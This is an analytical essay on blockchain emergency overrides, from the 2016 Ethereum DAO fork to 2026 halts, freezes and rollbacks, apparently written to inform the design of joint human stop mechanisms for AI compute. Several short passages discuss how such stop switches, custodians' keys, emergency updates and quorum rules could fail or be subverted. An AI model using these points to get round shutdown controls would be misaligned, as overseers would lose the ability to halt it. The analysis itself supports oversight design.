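The case against the fork began with The DAO's own terms, which stated that its code set out all the conditions of the deal. An open letter purportedly from the thief, quoted in Fortune (2016) the day after the theft, relied on these terms. The writer said they had studied the code, found a feature that rewarded splitting with additional ether, and "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether". Reijers and colleagues note that people dispute whether the letter is genuine, but many in the community also believed that if the code is the law, whatever it allows is legal, and investors who misread it have only themselves to blame.

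Myers points out in *"Code Is Law" Shall Be The Whole Of The Law* that the slogan can be used equally well to defend the fork. Ethereum itself is also code, and its users can change it. If whatever the code does is right, then a new version of Ethereum that moves the thief's balance is right too. The slogan can't settle the argument because it doesn't establish which code takes precedence. The stronger objection to the fork was that people had bought ether believing that nobody could take it from them except under rules they knew beforehand.

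Opponents also feared that one rescue would lead to others. Ethereum's other planned hard forks were for technical reasons, and opponents argued that once users had made an exception for a moral and political one, more people with losses would ask for help. People did ask, but Ethereum's users refused to repeat the rescue. The fork has therefore not led to the further rescues that opponents feared on Ethereum, though this doesn't show what users of other networks will do.

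The charge of a conflict of interest has more support. Morris reports the dissenters' complaint that influential backers of the fork had put money into The DAO and stood to gain from the refund. Reijers and colleagues describe the core developers as heavily invested. In *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd complained of pressure on opponents, citing a message in which Slock.it asked for the identity of anyone organising against a hard fork. None of this proves that self-interest decided the outcome. With 15% of all ether in the fund, almost any large holder had something at stake, and even those who had invested nothing could expect to lose if the thief sold 3.6 million ether at once. The coin vote Todd demanded would not have solved the problem he described, because the people with the most ether would have had the most votes.

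Supporters of the fork replied that people should be able to overrule software. An article in Vice argued that where no central authority can apply the law, the community has a duty to step in. Other supporters thought strict rule by code could wait until Ethereum was more mature. A contributor to the forum thread *DAO hard-fork voting on ethpool & ethermine* (2016) contrasted the theft with the loss of customers' coins at Mt. Gox, a Bitcoin exchange. By the time anyone discovered that loss, the coins had gone to many owners, so nobody could have moved them back in one step, whereas the DAO's ether was still in a few known accounts.

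This last point is the best argument for the fork, and the record supports it. The refund took money only from the thief, and no honest person had accepted the stolen ether as payment. It is also an argument for acting only in very unusual conditions. If the lock had lasted two days instead of 27, the thief could have sold the coins to thousands of people, and a fork would have had to take the coins from those buyers to repay the investors.

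### Who decided?

Reijers and colleagues interpret the episode using the work of Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who later supported the Nazis, though they don't accept his conclusions. Schmitt rejected the idea that a legal system could run like a machine, on rules alone and without a ruler. He argued that an emergency the rules don't cover would eventually arise, and that the sovereign is whoever decides that it is an emergency and what to do about it. Reijers and colleagues see the DAO theft as such an emergency, and Ethereum's core developers and the Foundation as the sovereign. This group first discussed the options privately. It got exchanges to halt trading, set the terms of the coin vote and chose the block at which the vote would end. On this reading, the miners and users who installed the new software merely approved a decision that others had already made.

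Buterin published a remedy within hours of the theft, before the public had time to debate it, and a small group decided what people could vote on and when. Turnout was around 5%, so the vote hardly counts as a mandate.

But this view doesn't easily explain the failed freeze. The developers proposed, wrote and released it, and according to Hacking Distributed it had resounding support from the community. Then a few outside researchers published a blog post, and the miners dropped the plan within two days. By then the Foundation's own blog had advised them to drop it, but only because the researchers were right. A sovereign in Schmitt's sense doesn't usually need the consent of people who can leave, and those who rejected the hard fork did leave, taking a working copy of the ledger with them. Reijers and colleagues acknowledge this freedom to leave, and add that it would mean much less if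 people lost their savings by leaving.

It seems more accurate to say that the developers controlled the agenda. They could decide which remedies existed as working software and which one people got by default, and nobody else could realistically have written an alternative in a month. They needed the miners to put a remedy into effect, but they still had a lot of power for a group that no rule had appointed. *The DAO* (Santos 2018), a master's thesis that draws on interviews and Slock.it's internal messages, divides influence among developers, exchanges, miners and the Foundation. This fits the events better than the idea of a single sovereign.

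DuPont argues instead that the DAO promised government by code, but in the crisis everyone fell back on personal ties, negotiation and argument, "with nary a line of code in sight". He is right about how people reached agreement, but the code determined that they had 27 days to do it, let miners vote through the gas limit, and made the first remedy unworkable.

### What made the case unusual

Ethereum kept producing blocks throughout the 33 days, and people with no connection to The DAO could still make payments. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether the participants would have agreed to a halt, which would have interrupted everyone's business.

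The stolen property also existed only on the ledger, so the network's users could take it back by changing the ledger. This wouldn't work for a copied AI model, because a thief who has the file can run it on any suitable machines.

The decision took over a month and needed a lock that nobody had designed for the purpose. Even a much faster process would be far too slow for an alarm like those that OpenAI's teams have 30 minutes to assess, unless the machines stopped first and people debated afterwards.

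The Ethereum fork is only one case, and in many ways a favourable one for an override. The network was about a year old, its founder was active and widely trusted, and a single theft threatened 15% of all coins. Even so, the people trying to recover the money failed once before they succeeded. Members of other networks may behave differently when the loss is smaller and the thief has already spent the money.

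## Halts, freezes and reversals on other blockchains

Overrides are much more common on other blockchains than on Ethereum, whose users have never repeated the rescue of 2016. At least six other networks halted, froze accounts or reversed payments between April and November 2026, and one of them did so twice.

The table lists twelve cases and is not complete. The times are hard to compare because some projects reported how long the network was down and others reported how long the remedy took.

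| Date | Network | Override | Who decided, and quorum | Time | Cost to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | Bitcoin | Rollback | Developers, then miners with most of the computing power | Under a day | Lost rewards for miners of about 50 blocks |
| March 2013 | Bitcoin | Rollback | Developers and two large mining pools | Six to seven hours | Lost rewards for miners of 24 blocks |
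| October 2022 | BNB Chain | Halt, then freeze | 26 active validators, contacted one by one | Overnight | No payments during the halt |
| May 2025 | Sui | Freeze, then reversal | Validators; 90.9% of stake backed the reversal | About a week | Little |
| December 2025 | Gnosis Chain | Reversal by hard fork | Node operators | Weeks | Penalties for operators who didn't update |
| April 2026 | Arbitrum | Reversal, described as a freeze | 9 of 12 council members | One transaction | Little |
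| August 2026 | Harmony | Rollback | Project team | — | Loss of payments made after the attack |
| August 2026 | Cronos | Halt and rollback | 33 invited validators | 11 hours | Loss of nearly two hours of payments |
| September 2026 | Cosmos Hub | Halt | Validators; two thirds of voting power to restart | Over 24 hours | No payments during the halt |
| September 2026 | Zano | Rollback | Project team | About six days | Loss of a month of history |
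| October 2026 | Polygon | Freeze; hard fork proposed | All block producers | About a day | Little |
| November 2026 | Cosmos Hub | Halt | Validators; 67% of voting power to restart | 12 hours | No payments; exchanges suspended transfers |

Overrides are rare compared with thefts. The security firm CertiK counted 344 security incidents in the first half of 2026, 153 of them on Ethereum, according to Protos' *Harmony shuts down over AI fears* (2026). Only one override in the table, Arbitrum's, falls in those six months. In many cases, the incident was probably too small for anyone to suggest an override, or the thief had already moved the money elsewhere. But seven overrides in a little over seven months is still about one a month.

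### Bitcoin repaired its own mistakes

In August 2010 someone created about 184 billion bitcoins, although the rules allow only 21 million. The total exceeded the largest number the software could store, so it wrapped around, much as a car's mileage counter returns to zero after 999,999. The fake coins therefore passed the check that nobody spends more than they have. Developers released a fix within about five hours. Miners who installed it ignored the block containing the fake coins and built a new chain from the block before it. The next day this chain overtook the old one.

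In March 2013 a new version of Bitcoin's software accepted a block that older versions rejected, because of a limit in the older database that developers hadn't known about. The network split in two. Most of the mining power was on the new version, but developers persuaded two large mining pools, BTC Guild and Slush, to go back to the old one so that everybody could follow the same chain. Within hours the old version's chain was ahead, and the network discarded 24 blocks from the other chain.

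These cases show that the number of machines in a network is a poor guide to the number of people who have to agree to rewind it. *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* (Daodu, 2026) correctly argues that no mathematical law protects Bitcoin and Ethereum from a deliberate rewind. But it overstates the difficulty when it makes the common claim that coordinating thousands of independent miners or validators is practically impossible. In 2013, Bitcoin's developers needed the operators of only two pools. Bitcoin is far more valuable now, though, and people would argue much longer over any rewind.

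Developers of smaller networks have repaired similar faults. In 2022 an attacker on the QRL network used a malformed block to pay themselves a second mining reward of 25 million coins. The project responded with an emergency fork and called the incident its equivalent of Bitcoin's overflow bug (QRL, 2022). In June 2026 developers of Zcash, a coin designed for private payments, found a flaw that could in theory have let someone counterfeit unlimited coins. HODL FM reports that they removed the danger with a soft fork before publishing any technical details, then followed it with a hard fork.

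This kind of repair is fairly easy to agree on, because nobody thinks the software was meant to create 184 billion coins. Agreeing to reverse a theft from one application is harder, because the blockchain has worked as designed and its participants have to decide whether to take coins from one person and give them to another.

### Arbitrum's council acts as the thief

Some networks give this decision to an emergency council. Arbitrum, which runs on top of Ethereum, processes its users' payments itself, but contracts on Ethereum hold its core rules. Any nine of the twelve members of its Security Council can change those contracts immediately. In April 2026, someone who had robbed the financial service KelpDAO was holding about 30,766 ether on Arbitrum.

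The council took the money through Arbitrum's inbox, the contract that passes instructions from Ethereum to accounts on Arbitrum. The inbox normally attaches the sender's real address to each message. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council replaced this contract with a version that let it name any address as the sender. It then sent a message with the thief's address as the sender, moving the ether to an address from which only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release it, and restored the original contract. All three steps were a single operation, so nobody else could use the new function in between. The council's report dates this to 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on 21 April, but other accounts put it on the evening of the 20th, which was already the 21st in UTC.

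The council changed a recorded balance without the owner's signature, so the action was a reversal, although Arbitrum calls it a freeze and the victims didn't get the money back straight away. It required no fork. The council used a power the rules already gave it, so the operators of Arbitrum's computers had no new software to accept or reject. Opponents of Ethereum's 2016 fork could keep the old ledger running, but opponents on Arbitrum could only take their own money elsewhere.

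Most people who replied on Arbitrum's forum were grateful, but several asked what would stop the council from doing this again in a less clear case. They complained that it had published no criteria for using the power, and one asked whether the authorities had to request such an action, as seemed to have happened here. Another contributor, Robby Greenfield, approved of the rescue but pointed out that the ability to act as any address can be used for more than recovering stolen funds. He said Aave, a lending service affected by the same theft, had the opposite problem. It had about $8 billion exposed, and its voting process was too slow to adjust its risk settings in time.

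The council used its power narrowly, but the power itself is enormous, and anyone who obtained nine of the twelve keys could empty other people's accounts in the same way. A more favourable reply, which praised the council for having authority "within a narrow scope", therefore seems wrong. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, an analysis by the law firm Travers Smith, attributes the KelpDAO theft itself to weak governance arrangements rather than a straightforward flaw in code. A council with this much power gives such thieves another target.

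Arbitrum's council had no separate tool for stopping a thief, so it used a key that gave it full control of the network. If the custodians of a stop switch for AI compute only need to stop the machines, their keys should not let them do anything else.

### Cosmos Hub stops twice

Cosmos Hub, which connects a family of related blockchains, halted without using a council in September and November 2026, when its validators stopped producing blocks. The network needs a quorum of two-thirds of the voting power to run, so about a third can halt it, but restarting it takes about two-thirds.

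The Cosmos Hub was halted after an attacker captured the neighbouring network Neutron, stole coins and moved some of them to the Hub. iProUP's *Paralizaron de emergencia la red de la criptomoneda ATOM* (2026) dates the halt to 22 September. Protos' *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* reports that it lasted more than 24 hours and trapped 1.2 million ATOM, the Hub's own coin, worth over $2.2 million. The restart was due to include a refund of those coins. Neutron had also paused, trapping about another $5 million, and the attacker got away with only about a fifth of the $9.5 million taken.

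Everyone who used the Hub lost access for a day so that the validators could save $2.2 million. Freezing the attacker's account would have harmed bystanders much less. But a freeze requires software that recognises the account, while a halt only requires enough validators to switch off their machines. A network that hasn't prepared a freeze may therefore have to choose between halting for everyone and letting the attacker take the money.

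The validators stopped the Hub as a precaution at 22:51 UTC on November 30 because of a security flaw that, according to the Hub's team, nobody had exploited. They agreed privately on a block at which to stop rather than voting on the blockchain, since a public proposal would have taken time and alerted attackers. The repaired software came out at 02:30, and the team set the restart for 11:00, provided that validators with 67% of the voting power had installed it. The first new block came at 11:05, and by 11:19 more than 90% of the voting power was back, according to AltcoinLog's *Cosmos Hub restarts after 12-hour halt for binary-only security patch* (2026).

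During those 12 hours, nobody could complete a payment on the Hub or send coins through it to another network. Coin Insider's *Cosmos Hub Halted in Emergency Response* reports that the exchange Coinbase suspended ATOM deposits and withdrawals and accepted only orders with a fixed price limit, while its competitor Kraken warned of delays. Customers could still trade ATOM inside an exchange, because an exchange keeps its own accounts. Other Cosmos networks kept running because they produce their own blocks.

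The repaired software came without its source code, the readable text a program is built from. If the code had been published, an attacker could have compared it with the old version and found the flaw while many validators were still exposed. Cosmos Labs, which maintains the software, has a policy of distributing critical fixes privately before disclosing anything. The team published a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file, which validators could use to confirm that they had the file the team had released, but not to check what it would do.

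The validators therefore ran a program they couldn't inspect. They trusted its developers, probably with good reason, but if someone had bribed or hacked those developers, the same procedure would have put hostile software on most of the network within hours. The November halt is good evidence that independent operators can coordinate a stop and a restart within half a day. It also shows a risk in joint control of AI compute. If several custodians all install one supplier's emergency update without checking it, they have in effect handed control to that supplier.

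### Rollbacks erase honest payments too

Cronos is a blockchain supported by the exchange Crypto.com. It has 33 validators, who serve by invitation only, according to Protos' *Crypto.com-promoted Tectonic forces Cronos to halt, rewind*. On 30 August 2026 an attacker drove the price of a thinly traded coin up about a hundredfold in minutes. The attacker then used the coin, at its inflated price, as security to borrow $120.4 million in other coins from Tectonic, a lending service on Cronos.

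The Cronos team noticed the theft after about 36 minutes, but the validators took more than another hour to stop the network, even though there were only 33 of them. By then, 1 hour and 54 minutes had passed since the last block before the attack. The validators then discarded 10,961 blocks and restarted the network about 11 hours after the attack began. The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026) reports that this reversed about $111.2 million of the damage. The other $9.19 million had already moved to other networks, which the Cronos validators do not control.

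The rollback also erased every other payment from those two hours. If a customer had sent coins to an exchange during that time and sold them for dollars, the rollback would have put the coins back in the customer's account on Cronos, and the exchange would have paid for coins it no longer owned. More than a week later, the project was still working with exchanges and other platforms to make their records match.

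The Cronos team defended the rollback as a hard choice, because restarting without it would have left the attacker in control of the borrowed coins. The validators could also have kept the halt in place while developers wrote a change to the attacker's balances alone, as Ethereum's developers did for The DAO. That would have spared the bystanders' payments, but it would have meant a longer halt and some risk of error, since the attacker had borrowed from nine separate markets.

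Rollbacks become more disruptive the later people discover the problem. Zano, another network for private payments, announced in September 2026 that it would erase about 24 hours of history because a flaw had let someone create coins, according to Whale Alert's *Zano to Roll Back About 24 Hours of Chain History* (2026). By 1 October the rollback had grown to 30 days. The software had skipped one check on a type of account called a gateway address. An attacker used this flaw to create about 18.4 million of Zano's coins in a single transaction, then created more of them, along with another coin called fUSD. Whale Alert's *Zano Rewinds Blockchain After Verification Bug Enabled Minting Exploit* (2026) values the fake coins at more than $200 million and reports that the team traced possible effects through 65,301 transactions.

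Zano's privacy probably made this harder. Anyone can trace fake coins between accounts on an open ledger, but Zano hides who paid whom and how much, so investigators can often say only that a payment might include fake coins. The team promised to restore balances and reimburse losses. Even if it does both, it can't undo the purchases people made during the month of erased payments. A shopkeeper who accepted Zano's coins in early September, for example, had handed over the goods weeks before the payment was erased.

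Osmosis, an exchange in the Cosmos family, took 74 days to discover that an attacker had created 40 fake bitcoin tokens in June 2026, worth $3.6 million at the time. By then, a rollback would have erased more than two months of all users' trading to undo a fairly small theft.

A rollback also doesn't guarantee that people will trust a network again. An attacker created 3 trillion coins on Harmony on 11 August 2026, and the team later restored the ledger to its state before the attack. Soon afterwards the project decided to close the network and move its coin to Ethereum, saying that threats from "state actors and AI agents" had become too great. Users with coins in smart contracts had three days to withdraw them. Harmony's applications already held only about $150,000, down from a peak of more than $1 billion.

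### Freezes need guards

A freeze spares uninvolved users, but somebody has to keep enforcing it. At the end of October 2026, thieves moved coins stolen from the betting site Polymarket and the exchange Binance to accounts on the Polygon network. After both companies asked for help, all of Polygon's block producers, the validators chosen to assemble its blocks, added the thieves' addresses to a block list. This froze about 70.49 million POL, Polygon's coin, worth $6.5 million. The Polymarket thief had taken about 28 million POL but moved some of it before the freeze, which caught only 23.86 million.

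CryptoPotato's *Polygon Eyes Hard Fork to Recover 70.49 Million POL Stolen* describes how fragile this arrangement was. A block producer's software reads the list only when it starts, so every new address requires a restart, and the list doesn't cover every route a transaction can take. One thief offered a fee of about 219,450 POL (about $20,000) to anyone who would process a blocked payment. The thief also reportedly offered validators cash, according to CoinGape's *Polygon Proposes Hard Fork to Recover 70.49M Stolen POL* (2026). The locked funds were worth $6.5 million, so much larger offers were possible.

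How a network approves payments determines how hard it is to get around a freeze with a bribe. On Sui, validators with two thirds of the stake have to sign each transaction, so a freeze holds as long as validators with a little over a third of the stake refuse to sign. Sui's validators blocked $162 million this way in May 2025 after a theft from the exchange Cetus. On Polygon, the blocklist only filters what each producer puts into a block, so a single producer who took a bribe could presumably have let the payment through.

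A member of Polygon's validator support team therefore proposed a hard fork. At a fixed block, the software would set the balances of five addresses to zero and credit the same amounts to accounts that Polymarket and Binance had proved they owned. The proposal called this an extreme measure that should not become common practice. Participants were due to discuss it on 5 November, and developers expected to need about two weeks for the software and rehearsals. The fork also needed the validators' support. Only the freeze is known to have taken effect.

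Sui and Gnosis Chain did follow a freeze with a reversal. Sui's validators approved theirs about a week after the theft. Gnosis's reversal took weeks. It followed a theft in November 2025 from Balancer, a trading service that lost more than $116 million across several networks. HODL FM (2025) reports that Gnosis's hard fork took effect on 22 December, and that the project urged the remaining operators to update their software or face penalties. The Gnosis case is the closest parallel in the table to Ethereum's 2016 fork, because both involved a locked sum, a long public argument and a change to selected balances. Gnosis's freeze served the same purpose as The DAO's 27-day delay, except that the participants created the freeze themselves.

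### How many networks could do this?

Bybit (2025), a cryptocurrency exchange, made the largest attempt to count blockchains that can freeze funds. Its security laboratory examined 166 blockchains and reported finding code for freezing funds in 16 of them. It said another 19 could add such code with fairly small changes, for a total of 35, or about a fifth. The laboratory used an AI tool to search each network's software for functions that block addresses, filter transactions or change settings while the network runs, and researchers then checked the results.

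Protos' *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues* explains that five of the 16 networks, including BNB Chain and VeChain, write their block lists into their public software. Ten, including Sui and Harmony, use a settings file that validators, developers or the project's foundation manage privately. One network, Huobi Eco Chain, uses a smart contract. Anyone can read a list in public software, but people outside a project may not know that a private settings file exists.

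VeChain called the report "clickbait" and denied that its source code has a built-in freeze. It said that after a theft of $6.6 million in 2019, its community approved a one-time block list and then the destruction of 727 million coins. But VeChain also acknowledged that its software contains checks that let validators reject transactions from listed addresses once the community enables them, "rendering the affected assets immovable". Those checks are a freeze, so VeChain's real disagreement with Bybit is over who can switch it on. VeChain is right that a power requiring a community decision differs from one that a company can use alone.

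Bybit isn't neutral on this subject. Hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole $1.5 billion from it, including customers' money, so it has an interest in networks that can freeze stolen coins. It also competes with Binance, whose associated network, BNB Chain, is among the 16. These interests don't show that Bybit's count is wrong, but they are reasons for someone else to repeat it.

Seven networks in the table carried out an override after the survey appeared, which provides a partial check on its results. Harmony was among the 16, and Arbitrum and Cosmos were among the 19. Arbitrum's council needed only one transaction to add the missing function, use it and remove it, so Bybit was right to call the necessary changes minor. The other four, Gnosis, Cronos, Zano and Polygon, are on neither list. Bybit looked only for freezes, so it had no reason to include a network because of a possible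 rollback. That doesn't explain the absence of Polygon and Gnosis, where funds were frozen. Those two may not have been in the sample, or the search may have missed them. Absence from the 35 is therefore weak evidence that a network can't freeze an account.

Armin Reiter of A31 Labs, quoted by Protos, goes further and argues that any blockchain can add a freeze. He thinks networks differ in whether their validators or miners would accept it, and he expects Bitcoin's to refuse.

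### Which networks have been overridden

The record so far fits Reiter's view. Bitcoin has had no rollback by agreement since 2013, and its participants have never taken coins from a thief to repay a victim. Ethereum's participants have done this once, in the network's first year. The networks that were overridden in 2025 and 2026 are all much smaller than these two, and most have a recognisable team that can reach the validators quickly. BNB Chain was large by value, but with only 26 active validators in 2022, it had as few people to contact as the smaller networks.

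Small networks have more occasions for an override, because their software is less tested and a single theft can threaten a larger part of their value, so the table doesn't show that size alone protects a network. It is good evidence that groups of a few dozen can agree to stop or rewrite a network within hours, but few refusals make the news, so it is weak evidence of how likely they are to agree. A joint arrangement for AI compute would probably have a handful of custodians, so Arbitrum's council and the 33 validators of Cronos are closer comparisons than Bitcoin's miners.

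## Overrides that were refused or did not hold

People who lost money on Ethereum after 2016 have asked for the same help that The DAO's investors got, and each time Ethereum's users have turned them down. Elsewhere, one project dropped a rollback within days of announcing it, and the operators of another network stopped trading in a stolen coin, then reopened it by a single vote. These failures help explain why other overrides succeeded, because a feature that is just as common among the failures probably wasn't what made the others work.

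### The locked Parity wallets

In November 2017 a user called devops199 destroyed a program that 587 Ethereum wallets relied on, apparently by accident. Parity Technologies, which had written the wallets, kept most of their instructions in this program, a shared smart contract that nobody had claimed ownership of. The user claimed it and triggered its self-destruct command. The wallets still held about 513,000 ether, worth more than $150 million, but could no longer send it.

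In April 2018 Afri Schoedon of Parity proposed EIP-999, a hard fork that would, at an agreed block, restore a repaired copy of the program to its old address. It would have changed recorded code but not balances, which made it milder than the 2016 reversal.

In several ways this was a better case for an override than The DAO, because there was no thief, no deadline and no dispute over who owned the ether, and nobody else could have spent it. Yet the proposal lost a coin vote, with 55% against, 39% in favour and the rest indifferent. Holders of only about 4% of all ether took part, so the refusal had as weak a mandate as the 2016 fork. Parity, which wrote one of the two main programs for running Ethereum, could have released a version with the change anyway, but said it had no intention of splitting the network.

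Opponents thought Parity should bear the cost of its own mistake, and they didn't want Ethereum's developers to have to keep ruling on requests to recover lost funds. A related proposal, EIP-867, would have created a standard format for these requests. Such a procedure is harder to defend than rescuing one group of victims, because it invites everyone else to apply. Yoichi Hirai, one of the editors who processed Ethereum proposals, resigned because he feared that handling EIP-867 might break Japanese law.

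### Bybit's ether was already moving

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than 400,000 ether from the exchange Bybit, according to the technology writer Molly White. The stolen ether was worth about $1.5 billion, far more in dollars than the DAO theft, but was only about 0.3% of all ether. Arthur Hayes, co-founder of the exchange BitMEX, publicly asked Buterin to support a rollback. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, suggested that the community vote on it.

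Tim Beiko, who coordinates Ethereum's developers, explained why the 2016 remedy wouldn't work for the Bybit theft. The ether stolen from the DAO had stayed in a known place for a month, while the thieves began moving Bybit's immediately. The payment also looked valid on the ledger, because the thieves had tricked Bybit's staff into signing it. Since 2016, Ethereum had become connected to so many other services that undoing its payments would cause losses elsewhere.

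Five days after the theft, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) reported that the thieves had converted some of the ether to bitcoin and other coins, spread over thousands of addresses on several blockchains. A fork that changed selected balances would by then have taken ether from people who had bought it. Bybit had also replaced the missing ether within days through loans and purchases, so its customers had little reason to press for a fork, and no developers released software for one.

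A Blockworks commentary argued that Ethereum could roll back in principle, but only in an existential crisis like Bitcoin's counterfeit coins of 2010. That seems right, but its claim that the lack of action further proves Ethereum's history can't be changed is overstated. Ethereum's users turned down a remedy that would have recovered little and harmed many bystanders, so we can't infer from their refusal what they would do if a remedy worked and a large part of the network was at stake.

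### Flow gives up its rollback

On 27 December 2025 an attacker used a flaw in Flow, a blockchain popular for games and digital collectibles, to duplicate coins. About $3.9 million left the network through bridges, services that move value between blockchains. The validators halted Flow about six hours after the attack began. The Flow Foundation then planned to restart from a point before the attack, which would have erased everyone's payments from those hours.

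Alex Smirnov, co-founder of the bridge deBridge, objected that nobody had consulted his company. He asked Flow's validators not to run the rolled-back network until there was a plan for the people it would harm. A bridge that had received coins on Flow and paid out for them on another network would have lost those coins, just as exchanges could on Cronos. A customer who had moved money from another network onto Flow would have lost it on both. The rollback wouldn't have recovered the $3.9 million, because it was already on networks that Flow's validators don't control.

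The foundation dropped the rollback plan about two days later. Flow restarted with its history intact, restricted the accounts that had received counterfeit coins, and later destroyed those coins under temporary powers that the validators had approved. This was still an override, but it reversed much less than the rollback would have and was better for nearly everybody.

The bridge operators had no vote on Flow, but partners may stop dealing with a network whose ledger no longer matches their records. Such objections don't always prevent a rollback. Eight months later, the validators of Cronos went ahead with theirs, after a theft many times larger than Flow's. Links to other systems make a rollback more disruptive, but a large enough loss may still outweigh the disruption.

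### What anyone could freeze after the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance across ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes. They took some of it in stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and promises to redeem, usually for a dollar each. The issuer controls the smart contract that records who owns the tokens, and can use it to block any account.

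Four issuers froze about $2.67 billion, according to a count by the analysis firm TRM Labs reported in IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. Tether, the largest of them, says it froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes (The Paypers, *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*, 2026). Circle acted within roughly an hour. *Masks Off* (Torpey, 2026) points out that Circle's chief executive had said earlier in the year that the company would freeze coins only on a court order or at the direction of law enforcement.

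The thieves still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoins, worth about $2.4 billion, and no company could block those. Arbitrum's Security Council secured 8,426 ether that the thieves had moved to Arbitrum, but it had no power over ether on Ethereum. This was the council's second such rescue in about six months. In April, some users had worried that the council would step in again after the first. The second theft was as clear a case as the first, however.

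Stablecoin issuers froze funds quickly because each could act alone, which also means each can block an innocent customer. Torpey quotes the journalist Izabella Kaminska, who said that money that can be frozen was always just another form of traditional finance, and added that she saw nothing wrong with freezing. A data centre with one owner is similar to a stablecoin in that the owner can act alone.

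A freeze doesn't return the money to its rightful owners. Tether can issue them replacement tokens, but it has returned only about $1.2 billion of the more than $7 billion it says it has frozen.

Nobody is known to have proposed reversing the theft on Bitcoin or Ethereum. The argument in Washington was about freezes by companies. The Block's *President Trump says they're looking into Binance hack* (2026) reports that Senator Cynthia Lummis wanted Congress to pass the Clarity Act, a stalled bill on cryptocurrency, to give firms legal protection when they freeze funds quickly. Amanda Fischer of the campaign group Better Markets replied that the bill would have required issuers to freeze coins on a court order. Patrick Wilson of the Solana Policy Institute disagreed, saying that the bill protected voluntary, temporary holds made without a court order.

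Binance itself had once considered a Bitcoin rollback. In May 2019, thieves took about 7,000 bitcoins from it, worth $40 million. Its chief executive at the time, Changpeng Zhao, discussed asking miners to replace the blocks that had followed the theft. Binance still had the keys to the accounts the coins were stolen from, so it could have signed a new payment giving those coins to the miners as a fee. Each block then created 12.5 new bitcoins, so the fee would have equalled the new coins from 560 blocks, or almost four days of mining.

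CoinDesk (2019) reported that the idea met heavy criticism and that Jeremy Rubin, who had contributed to Bitcoin's code, had helped start the discussion. Zhao gave it up within hours, saying it could damage Bitcoin's credibility and split the network. In 2026 a block creates only 3.125 new bitcoins, so the 18,270 that the thieves still held would have paid for about 40 days of mining. Measured in days of mining, the bribe could have been ten times as large, yet nobody seems to have suggested it. But Binance had promised to cover its customers' losses from its own funds, which made an extreme remedy less urgent.

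### THORChain stops and restarts by a few votes

The thieves who robbed Bybit still had to exchange their ether for coins that were harder to trace. Nearly three quarters of the stolen funds went through THORChain, according to The Defiant's *Should THORChain Have Processed Bybit Hack Funds?*. THORChain is a network for swapping coins between blockchains without a company in the middle. About 90 operators, called nodes, hold the coins jointly and can vote to change the network's settings, including one that stops all trade in ether. That setting applies to everyone, so using it also stops honest traders from trading ether there.

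THORChain (2025) recorded in its February update that some node operators wanted to pause swaps while they wrote code to deal with the stolen coins, and others wanted to keep trading. On 27 February, six days after the theft, three nodes voted for a halt and ether trading stopped for 23 minutes.

Both changes were made under the same voting rule. Settings of this kind need a minimum of about three votes, according to an announcement by THORChain's developers. Once a proposal has enough votes, the side with more wins, and nodes that haven't voted don't count. So three votes to none could stop ether trading for everybody, and four votes to three could restart it.

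Supporters of a halt later imposed another one. THORChain regularly replaces some of its nodes, and each rotation erases the recorded votes. A rotation took place during this halt, but ether trading stayed closed even though no votes for the halt remained on record. *Allow Node supermajority to SetMimir without manual Admin lock-in*, a proposal for THORChain's software, explains that a setting should change only when someone actively votes, and never automatically during a rotation "while no one is paying attention". The halt's survival suggests that the live network worked this way.

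Both sides then had to vote again. Trading reopened by 19 votes to 18, so about a fifth of the 90 nodes decided for all of them. The other 53 had no recorded position, but they weren't necessarily indifferent, because some may have voted before the rotation and not voted again.

The same 37 votes would have produced different results under other rules. If lifting a halt had required a majority of all 90 nodes, or 46 votes, trading would have stayed closed with only 18 nodes supporting the halt. If starting a halt had required two thirds, or 60 votes, trading would never have stopped. THORChain protects some safety settings more strongly. One safeguard prevents nodes that are being forced out from signing, and *Filter forced-to-leave nodes from TSS keygen and GG20/ECDSA keysign*, another software proposal, lets nodes switch it off only with a supermajority.

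Money may also have influenced the node operators who voted to keep trading open. THORChain earned $5.5 million from the laundering, according to The Defiant. Many THORChain supporters also believed on principle that operators of a neutral network shouldn't judge its users. It isn't clear from the vote count which reason mattered more.

THORChain's rules let a small number of nodes halt trading, then let a slightly larger number reopen it while most nodes didn't respond. A low quorum for an emergency halt makes sense for AI compute, because an alarm may come when only a few custodians are awake. But the rules would also have to specify how long the halt lasts, how many votes can lift it and what happens to custodians who don't respond.

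### Why were some overrides refused?

The table compares The DAO, the one case in which Ethereum's users agreed to a recovery, with the other proposals to recover lost or stolen coins. The shares are approximate, and those for Binance in 2026 cover only the coins the thieves still held after the freezes.

| Case | Share of the network's coins | Time to act | Coins spread to other networks or buyers | What people disputed | Result |
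|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | 15% at risk | About a month | No | Whether it was theft at all | Reversal |
| Parity, 2017–2018 | 0.5% | Unlimited | No | Who should pay for a mistake | Refused |
| Binance, 2019 | 0.04% of bitcoin | Hours | Not at first | Little | Dropped |
| Bybit, 2025 | 0.3% of ether | Hours | Yes | Little | No software released |
| Flow, 2025 | Perhaps 1–2% by value | Hours | Partly | Little | Rollback dropped, fake coins destroyed |
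| Binance, 2026 | 0.35% of ether, 0.1% of bitcoin | Minutes | Yes | Little | No known proposal |

Parity's users had all the time they wanted to get an override approved, but it was still refused. A clear wrong was not enough either. Hardly anyone doubted that Bybit was the victim of a theft, yet its override was refused, while The DAO's was approved even though many people in 2016 sincerely believed that its code had allowed the withdrawal. Links to other systems can't explain every refusal, because restoring the Parity wallets would have affected no other network.

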